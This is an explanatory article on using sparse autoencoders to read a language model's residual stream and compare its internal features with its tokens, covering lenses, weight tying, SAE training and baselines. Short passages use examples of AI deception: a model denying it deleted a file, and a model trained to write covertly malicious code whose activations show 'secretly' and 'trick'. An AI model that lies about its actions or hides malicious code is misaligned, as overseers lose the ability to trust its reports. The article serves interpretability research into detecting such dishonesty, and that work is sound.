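# Sparse autoencoder analysis of the residual stream: comparing a language model's internal features with its tokens

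## The residual stream, tokens and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoder analysis of the residual stream is a method for examining what a language model computes between reading one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) and writing the next. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. The residual stream is a vector, or long list of numbers, that the model keeps for each token and updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that splits this vector into a few active parts called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a place. Tokens also have vectors of the same length, so researchers can compare features with tokens and measure how closely they agree. Researchers are interested partly because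 a model's internal state might reveal when it represents one thing and writes another.

### One token's path through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position in a text can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. One example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because studying it takes little compute. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 numbers, according to Modular's *Language model head*, a tutorial on building the model.

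When the model reads a token, it looks up that token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is the token's embedding, and it becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the position in the sequence.) From here on the layers only add. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each layer has two parts, and each part reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The attention part consists of several heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the update in one line. Writing h(ℓ) for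 the stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what attention and the MLP contribute:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

After the last layer L, the model normalises the vector, which puts it on a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities:

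p(next token) = softmax(U · norm(h(L)))

The program running the model then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds it back in as the next input.

### Two tokens at every position

The residual stream at a given position starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Comparing an internal vector with "the token" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the two they mean.

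Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, traced the changeover in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the network as though it were the final one, and lists the tokens that score highest. Here are some of their readings from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform:

| Token just read | Token that follows in the article | Layers 0–6 | Layers 14–17 | Layers 18–20 | Layers 21–26 |
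|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| musical | chord | musical | musical | musical | instrument |
| chord | into | chord | itself | into | into |
| the | intensities | the | SequentialGroup, various, individual | individual | various, frequency, frequencies |

A researcher who compared the late-layer vector at "chord" with the word "chord" would find a mismatch, as they would at most other positions in this harmless encyclopedia article. The mismatch would reflect only an offset of one token. Using 1,000 Wikipedia passages, Lys and colleagues located the switch from input to output at around layer 17 in this model. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar switch at other depths.

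In the "musical" row, the model's top prediction by the last layers is "instrument", but the article continues with "chord". When a model processes text from another source, the next token can differ from its prediction. Even when it generates the text itself, sampling sometimes picks a less likely token. The second comparison is therefore better made with the model's output distribution than with the actual next token.

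The depth of the switch also varies between transformers. In *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist (2020) looked for the same pattern in a larger GPT-2 and was surprised to find that the early layers almost never looked like the input. Some trace of the input remained. The current input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and a rare word such as "plasma" ranked much closer to the top.

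What a layer appears to contain also depends on the method used to decode it. Lombardo and colleagues trained a correction for each layer of eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, so that the intermediate vectors lined up better with the unembedding. With the correction, the token the model eventually chose already ranked first at about 20% of positions after the first layer. With the plain logit lens, this almost never happened until the last layers. A middle layer may look like gibberish only because its vectors use coordinates that the lens does not fit.

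### One table or two

Some models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens, which is called weight tying. In GPT-2, for example, the row that represents "chord" in the input is also used to score "chord" as the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many SAE studies, has a separate matrix for each step. Its configuration file on Hugging Face turns tying off and lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so each matrix has about 525 million parameters.

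Savings of that size are the usual reason to tie the matrices, and they matter most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the Qwen3 family ties its matrices up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. A model's family name doesn't show whether its matrices are tied. Llama-3.2 ties them but Llama-3.1-8B does not, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026).

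When a model has separate input and output vectors for each token, researchers can compare its features with either set. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's input vector and its output vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so on average a token's two vectors are about as unrelated as two random directions. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) concludes that the same direction in the stream can stand for different tokens depending on which matrix a researcher uses to read it.

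Tying removes the ambiguity, but an "embedding" taken from a tied model is mostly an output vector. Lopardo and colleagues compared the single matrix of a tied OLMo-1B with the two matrices of an untied one, after fitting the best linear map between each pair. The tied matrix resembled the output matrix (0.719) more than the input matrix (0.525). The two models were trained on different versions of the data, which weakens the comparison a little, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, another tied and untied pair, showed the same ordering. The proposed explanation is that the output end sends much stronger training signals early on, and strengthening the input end's signals did reduce the bias.

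Models with tied embedding and unembedding matrices differ from models with separate ones even before any layer has acted. With separate matrices, the direct path from embedding to unembedding can store which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". In GPT-2, whose matrices are tied, nostalgebraist notes that sending a token's embedding straight to the output gives nearly all the probability to that same token.

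### Why single neurons were hard to read

Looking at what activates each neuron in a language model mostly fails to show what the model represents, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

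The residual stream is even harder to interpret because it has no neurons. Neurons are in the MLPs, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives some reason to expect each number to have its own meaning. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get exactly the same model with entirely different numbers in the vector. Any meaning must therefore lie in directions, which researchers have to find.

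A language model may have a great many features. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

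The pentagon also shows how packed features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a fully active feature makes each of its two neighbours look 31% active. The other two features read −0.81, but a function that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. If features are rarely active together, the remaining noise is tolerable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises this regime as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them.

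Results from toy networks do not establish what happens in large ones, and some researchers now dispute that superposition is the right explanation for polysemantic neurons. Such neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four situations, which are equally common, never overlap, and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.

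Crowding in the residual stream is still plausible. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Tokens take up space too. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) treats embeddings, unembeddings and features as drawing on the same supply of nearly perpendicular directions.

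An SAE is meant to undo the packing by rebuilding each vector as a sum of just a few entries from a learned dictionary, which has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Each entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction and, on any given token, an activation that sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. Most features have an activation of zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Most of those features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. The same procedure applies to the residual stream, where a feature's direction lies in the same space as the embeddings and unembeddings, which makes it possible to compare features with tokens. The sum never matches the original vector perfectly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

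### Three differences called a mismatch

The claim that a model's internal features do not match its tokens can mean three things. The features may differ from the token just read, differ from the next token, or conflict with what the text as a whole asserts, and only the third kind of mismatch is relevant to honesty.

The layers are meant to make the residual stream differ from the token just read. If the stream still held only "chord" at layer 20, the earlier layers would have added nothing from the rest of the sentence.

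A difference from the next token is nearly as ordinary, though it can look more suspicious. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read its activations with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that lists the words a vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. At the fragment "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top word over a range of layers was "orange", because the model was following the instruction to concentrate on citrus. "Orange" matches neither the token just read nor the next one, "edly", which became the top word in the final layers.

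Plans and intermediate steps also appear in the activations. Given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "night", the model had "fight" in its activations at the start of the second line, several words before writing it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the preceding word changed too, and the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The paper places most such content in a middle band, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The start of the band is less certain than the end, because the lens may fail to read the early layers.

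Language models learn some features that aren't needed to predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) defines a feature as useless for this purpose if some optimal next-token predictor could do without it. Its example is the position of a board-game piece when that position doesn't affect which moves are possible next.

A feature can differ from a token without conflicting with what the text asserts, because a single token usually asserts nothing. Suppose a user asks a model whether it deleted a file, the model answers "No", and a feature for deletion is active. That feature differs from the word "No" whether the answer is true or false, and it would very likely be active in both cases because the question was about deletion. Detecting a lie would require evidence that the model represents the file as deleted, which is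 a claim about a particular file that can be true or false, whereas a feature often represents only a topic.

A concept can be active inside a model and absent from its text without contradicting that text. When Claude is asked for "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", it answers "8", and a lens applied to its activations shows "spider", which is consistent with the answer. The same lens shows "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. Code that passes for ordinary work implies that it is ordinary, and those two words are evidence against that. Someone still has to establish what the words refer to and whether they had any effect on the code.

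## Obtaining a sparse autoencoder for a residual stream

An SAE normally fits only one model at one layer, so a researcher either downloads one made for that layer or trains a new one. Downloading an SAE means accepting its makers' choices of model and layer, the point in the layer where the SAE takes its input vector, the training text, the number of features, and the rule that keeps most features at zero. A researcher who trains a new one makes these choices directly.

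### Model, layer and reading point

Training an SAE requires the model's internal vectors, so outside researchers work with models whose weights they can download. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, but they worked at OpenAI, which developed the model.

They chose a layer near the end of the network, where they expected many features but not yet specialisation in predicting the next token. This layer was five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for using layer 25 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Earlier layers tend to represent words and syntax, and the last ones the next token and the format of the output.

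A comparison with tokens needs SAEs from both before and after the residual stream switches to representing the next token, which happens at around layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE from after the switch will mostly show what the model is going to predict.

SAEs can also be trained at several places within each layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs trained on the outputs of the attention heads, on the output of the MLP, and on the residual stream after the MLP has added its result. The residual stream SAEs are the ones to compare with tokens. The attention SAEs are trained on the heads' outputs before a matrix maps them into the stream, so their features' directions lie in a different space from the embeddings. File names often mark the residual stream location as "resid_post". Many suites count layers from zero, so "layer 20" is the twenty-first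 block.

### Training text and number of features

SAEs for base models are usually trained on text like the model's pretraining data. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues trained the base-model SAEs a little further on conversations made up of real user prompts and responses from the Gemma models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that Goodfire instead trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on chat logs. It also reports that as typos increase in GPT-2's input, spurious concepts become active in its layer-6 features. SAE readings may therefore be unreliable on text unlike the training data.

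Training SAEs on a narrow range of text can also make them worse at reconstructing other text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a set of SAEs trained only on programming text, with 110 million tokens for each layer. According to its documentation, earlier versions, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final ones do.

The length of the training passages also matters. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and thought this might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. If a model lies about something that happened thousands of tokens earlier, a 64-token passage can't include both the lie and the event.

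Researchers sometimes apply an SAE to a model related to the one it was trained on. *Illusory Pattern Perception* uses an SAE made for a Llama chat model on a DeepSeek reasoning model derived from Llama as well. This can work, since most features seem to carry over when a base model becomes a chat model. It is easy to check how well the SAE reconstructs the new model's vectors before relying on it.

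The number of features, or width, ranges from about 16,000 to 1 million in the Gemma Scope 2 suite. Wider SAEs reconstruct vectors better and contain features that narrower ones miss completely. They also split broad features into finer ones, so one feature for "deception" in a narrow SAE might correspond to several in a wide one. Wider SAEs also need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so ten times as many features require about four times as many tokens.

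Many features in large dictionaries also die during training, meaning that they stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' SAEs died. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by starting each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and adding a small loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

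### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns a vector x into a list of feature activations f, which is much longer than x. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has one row in W_enc, which measures how much of the feature x appears to contain. The result of this measurement is the pre-activation, and the function σ sets most pre-activations to zero. Each feature also has one column in W_dec, its decoder direction, which usually has length 1. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

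loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

where the first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error and S is a penalty for using many features. Some designs need no penalty.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose x = (3, 4, 1), the offsets are zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both the encoder and the decoder. The pre-activations are then 3, 4 and 5.

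If the SAE keeps only the largest activation, it uses the third feature to reconstruct x = (3, 4, 1) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The error is (0, 0, 1), which has squared length 1. Since x has squared length 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, this one feature leaves 1/26, or about 4%, of the squared length unexplained.

If the SAE keeps two activations, it adds the second feature, with activation 4, and the reconstruction becomes (3, 8, 0). The error is now (0, −4, 1), which leaves 17/26 of the squared length unexplained. Adding this feature makes the reconstruction much worse because the second and third directions overlap and the encoder counts the shared part twice.

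This is why the encoder needs its own weights. If training changes the first feature's row to (1, −0.75, 0) and the second's to (−4/3, 1, 0), both give 0 on x, and the reconstruction with two features is again (3, 4, 0). This fix is incomplete, because on the vector (0, 4, 0) the second feature correctly gives 4 but the third still gives 3.2, which makes the sum wrong.

Choosing the best few features for each vector is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast exact method is known (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*). The encoder is a quick approximation, and the accuracy it loses is called the amortisation gap. Slower search methods that pick features one at a time can recover some of that accuracy.

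### Four rules for sparsity

The earliest SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and an L1 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. In the example, if only the third feature is active with activation z, the loss is (5 − z)² + 1 + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5 instead of 5, and the reconstruction is 10% too small in the first two coordinates. The L1 penalty also requires decoder directions of fixed length. Otherwise, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

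TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues adopted for language models, keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it does not shrink the activations, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly. However, every token gets exactly k features. If k is 50, a comma gets as many features as the most informative word in the sentence, and some of the comma's features may be active only to reach 50.

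BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With k = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations in the batch, so some tokens get more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's features don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. It leaves pre-activations above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. With thresholds of 4.5 in the example, only the third feature stays active, at its full value of 5. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, its gradient is zero or undefined, so training uses an approximate gradient.

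In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK reconstructed vectors better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Each team prefers the rule it helped develop, and the differences between TopK and JumpReLU seem small. A rule that lets the number of active features vary has a practical advantage for measuring a mismatch, because a weak feature is less likely to be active just to make up a fixed number.

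### Public suites

Most researchers can begin with an SAE that already exists. These suites cover every layer of most of the models they include:

| Suite | Models | Features per SAE | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 set (2024) | GPT-2 small | 32,000 and up | TopK |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | 16,000 and up | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | two widths per layer | TopK, k = 50 |
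| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, about 10 to 150 active |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, k = 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2 is the best fit for work on honesty because it includes SAEs for the chat model at every size. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has SAEs for only one chat model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the rest are for base models. Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. This method trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector without the later features. It is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off in some cases because a more specific feature covers those cases.

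According to Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, the download has one set of folders that covers a few layers with many widths and sparsity levels, and another that covers every layer with fewer options. A width of about 262,000 with 30 to 60 active features is a sensible start for most purposes. People can also browse features online without downloading anything, for example on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page.

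*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives a typical setup. The researchers loaded Gemma-2-9B's chat model with a standard library and a Gemma Scope SAE with the sae_lens library. They captured the residual stream at layer 20 and passed it through the encoder, which gave 16,384 activations per token. Some SAEs need a normalised vector, and overlooking this can ruin the procedure. Gao and colleagues subtracted each vector's mean and scaled the result to length 1 before encoding, whereas McDougall and colleagues built the scaling into the finished weights, so their SAEs take the raw vector.

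The older suites remain in use. Liu, Joshi and colleagues used the GPT-2 set, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), partly because the features in these suites already have written descriptions.

Training a new SAE makes sense when no suite covers the model, or when the existing SAEs reconstruct the relevant text poorly. *REINS-SAE*, for instance, includes SAEs for Qwen3.5-4B, which Qwen-Scope leaves out, and the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers a model newer than Gemma Scope 2. A researcher may also want a design the general suites don't offer, such as one that anchors features to the vocabulary or handles the current token separately.

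Training an SAE on a small model's residual stream takes modest compute. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained most of the SAEs in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* on 1 billion tokens, which took 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Their largest runs took up to three days on a data-centre card.

### Measuring the quality of a reconstruction

The simplest measure is L0, the average number of active features per token. It describes sparsity and says nothing about accuracy.

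The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs residual stream vectors. It is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than guessing the average.

The third measure is the effect on the model. Researchers replace the residual stream with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and record how much its next-token loss rises. Lawson and colleagues report these values for SAEs with 32 active features and 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions:

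| Model | FVU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

An increase of 0.759 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 47% of what it was. For Llama it falls only to about 71%, although the Llama SAE leaves three times as much variance unexplained. A small error can evidently make predictions much worse if it removes something the later layers use, so both the unexplained variance and the increase in loss are worth checking.

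Some papers instead report the percentage of loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with replacing the whole stream by zeros. Zeroing the stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can still score high. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the stream is zeroed. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 then recovers 98.2%. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 SAE also scored 98.2%, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

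### Oversized vectors at the first position

In many models, the residual stream vector at the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the vectors at other positions. The usual explanation is that attention heads attend to the first token when they have no useful information to move from other tokens, and the model builds an unusual vector there to support this.

Extremely long vectors can dominate training. If one vector is 100 times as long as another, the same relative error counts 10,000 times as much in the squared loss. The Qwen team therefore removed extremely long vectors from the training data, and found them most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Gao and colleagues scaled vectors to length 1, which also stops long vectors from counting more. Lawson and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the marker that begins a text.

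An SAE trained without such vectors can't be expected to describe them sensibly. An average mismatch score over a text should exclude the first position, because its single meaningless value may outweigh the rest.

### What the features leave out

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls smoothly as an SAE gets wider, but that the curve fits much better if it levels off above zero. For GPT-4, with n features of which k are active, they fitted this formula for the normalised error:

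L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 features and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term is 0.20 regardless of n, so if the formula held at any size, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained at that sparsity. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that adding features alone won't eliminate the unexplained variance.

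Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 vectors from each of their Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 setups and found that a linear function of the original vector could predict between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half.

The three-dimensional example suggests why part of the error is predictable. With one active feature, the error is (0, 0, 1), which is the third coordinate of x. This error comes from a direction missing from the dictionary, and a linear function predicts it perfectly. With two active features, the error is (0, −4, 1), mostly because the wrong pair of features passes the cut. Which features pass varies from vector to vector, and a single linear function cannot capture that variation.

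As SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but both suggest that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could find. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

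Wider and narrower SAEs reconstructed the same tokens poorly, so a researcher who finds a badly reconstructed token may not be able to improve its reconstruction by downloading a wider SAE.

### Features that appear at one layer

Because the residual stream mostly keeps what earlier layers wrote, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and remain on. To test this, they trained a single SAE on vectors from all layers of a model, so that the same feature could appear at any layer.

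For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, but that layer varied widely across tokens. The variance of the layer number at which a feature was active was only about 1% to 10% as large for a single token as over all tokens. This pattern largely remained after the researchers corrected for changes in the stream's coordinates from layer to layer.

Part of the effect could come from the sparsity rule, which sets a feature to zero if it is still present but no longer among the 32 strongest. Either way, an SAE at layer 20 can miss a feature that was clearly visible at layer 17.

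### Why an inactive feature proves little

In the earlier example, the model answers "No" when a user asks whether it deleted a file. If the researcher finds no active feature for deletion at that token, this is not enough to conclude that the model does not represent the file as deleted, or that its answer is sincere.

The three-feature example shows why this does not follow. The vector (3, 4, 1) extends 3 units along the first feature's direction, but when only one feature can be active, the first feature's activation is zero because the third feature already accounts for that part of the vector. No feature represents the third coordinate. If that coordinate encoded the fact about the file, the SAE would explain 96% of the vector's squared length, but its features would not reflect the deletion.

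Real SAEs leave more room than that for missed features. With an FVU of 0.1, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the vector's difference from the average, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.32. If 50 perpendicular features contributed equally to the explained 90% of the variance, each would account for 1.8%, so the unexplained 10% could hold five more features of the same size.

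An active feature is better evidence than an inactive one, although SAEs trained from different random seeds do not learn identical features. To support a claim that information is absent at a token, a researcher can check the reconstruction error there and look at neighbouring layers and other SAEs. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the original vectors, is a more direct check because it can also use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If a probe distinguishes deleted files from untouched ones and the SAE's features do not, the information was in the stream and the SAE lost it.

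## Comparing feature directions with token embeddings

The most direct way to relate an SAE's features to words is to find the token whose embedding is closest in angle to each feature's decoder direction. Embeddings and decoder directions lie in the same space, so a researcher can measure the angle between them from the weights of the SAE and the model, without running either on text.

### Finding the nearest token

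The procedure starts by scaling every decoder direction and every embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity of a feature and a token is then the sum of the products of their coordinates. The token with the highest cosine is the feature's nearest token, and that cosine is its alignment score. For feature i with direction d(i), and token v with embedding w(v):

s(i) = max over all tokens v of cos(d(i), w(v))

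A feature may lie almost equally close to several tokens, so the second-highest cosine is also worth recording. The gap ratio, (first − second) / first, measures how much closer the feature lies to its nearest token than to the second nearest.

Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the embedding of "street" is (2, 2, 1) and the embedding of "road" is (2, 1, 2). Both embeddings have length 3. The cosine with "street" is (1.2 + 1.6)/3 = 0.93, the cosine with "road" is (1.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, and the gap ratio is 0.29.

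Scaling the vectors discards their lengths, which probably loses little information. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), swapping the directions of two tokens' activation vectors changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

The only practical difficulty is memory. Comparing 128,256 features with Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens gives over 16 billion cosines, which take up about 66 gigabytes. The usual solution is to process a few thousand features at a time and keep only the top one or two cosines for each feature.

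### Input embeddings or unembeddings

If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the researcher has to choose which token vectors to compare features with. A feature close to a token's input embedding resembles the vector the model receives for that token, whereas a feature close to a token's unembedding raises that token's score as the next output. Input embeddings are therefore better suited to features in early layers, and unembeddings to features in late layers.

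Converting between input and output embeddings is unreliable. When Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the input vectors of an untied OLMo-1B to its output vectors, the average cosine between a token's two vectors rose only to 0.574 after mapping. A late-layer feature that strongly promotes "Paris" could thus have almost no similarity to the input embedding of "Paris". A researcher should check both matrices before concluding that a feature has no matching token.

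### How high a cosine chance produces

Even a random direction has a nearest token, so an alignment score needs a baseline. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036.

The nearest token is the best of V candidates, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so its cosine will be several standard deviations above 0. For normally distributed values, the expected maximum is at most √(2 ln V) standard deviations, by a short proof that appears in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025). Combining the two results gives

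chance level ≈ √(2 ln V / d)

The formula gives 0.17 for GPT-2 small (V = 50,257, d = 768) and 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B (V = 128,256, d = 4,096), which slightly overstates the level. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) states a correction for finite V that lowers these values to about 0.15 and 0.07. A large dictionary also makes a high match by chance more likely. Among 24,576 random directions in GPT-2's space, the best single match would reach about 0.22.

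Real embeddings are spread unevenly, which can raise the baseline a great deal. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, measured the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. The average was positive in every model. In GPT-2 small it was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.054, about 1.5 times that of random vectors.

An average of 0.27 means that the embeddings share a common direction. If each embedding has length 1, their mean has length √0.27 ≈ 0.52, and a feature pointing exactly along that mean has an average cosine of 0.52 with the tokens in the vocabulary. Such a feature would score three times the chance level without identifying any particular token.

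The shared direction can also make a good match look worse. An SAE has a learned offset, which can absorb whatever all the vectors have in common. A feature for "Manhattan" then needs to represent only what distinguishes "Manhattan" from the average token. Even if it did this perfectly, its cosine with the raw embedding would be only about √(1 − 0.27) = 0.85.

One way to correct for unevenness in the embeddings is to subtract the average embedding from each one before taking cosines, as *Kronecker Embeddings* does. This method follows a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that the directions word vectors share mostly encode word frequency. The size of the correction depends on the model. Of the six recent models that *Kronecker Embeddings* examined, GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much unevenness as the next highest.

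Centring doesn't remove every irregularity, so the safest baseline is the SAE's other live features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) argues that a random direction is a weak control in experiments that add directions to the residual stream, because it almost certainly lies outside the region the model's vectors occupy. The paper therefore also uses 20 other live features from the same dictionary as controls. To test alignment with a token, a researcher can compare a feature's cosine with "Manhattan" to the cosines of all the other live features with "Manhattan". If many of them are nearly as high, the match reflects the token's position more than anything specific to the feature.

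### Features that respond to one token

Token names should work best for single-token features, which fire almost only on one vocabulary item and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such features among 3.9 million features from SAEs for six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

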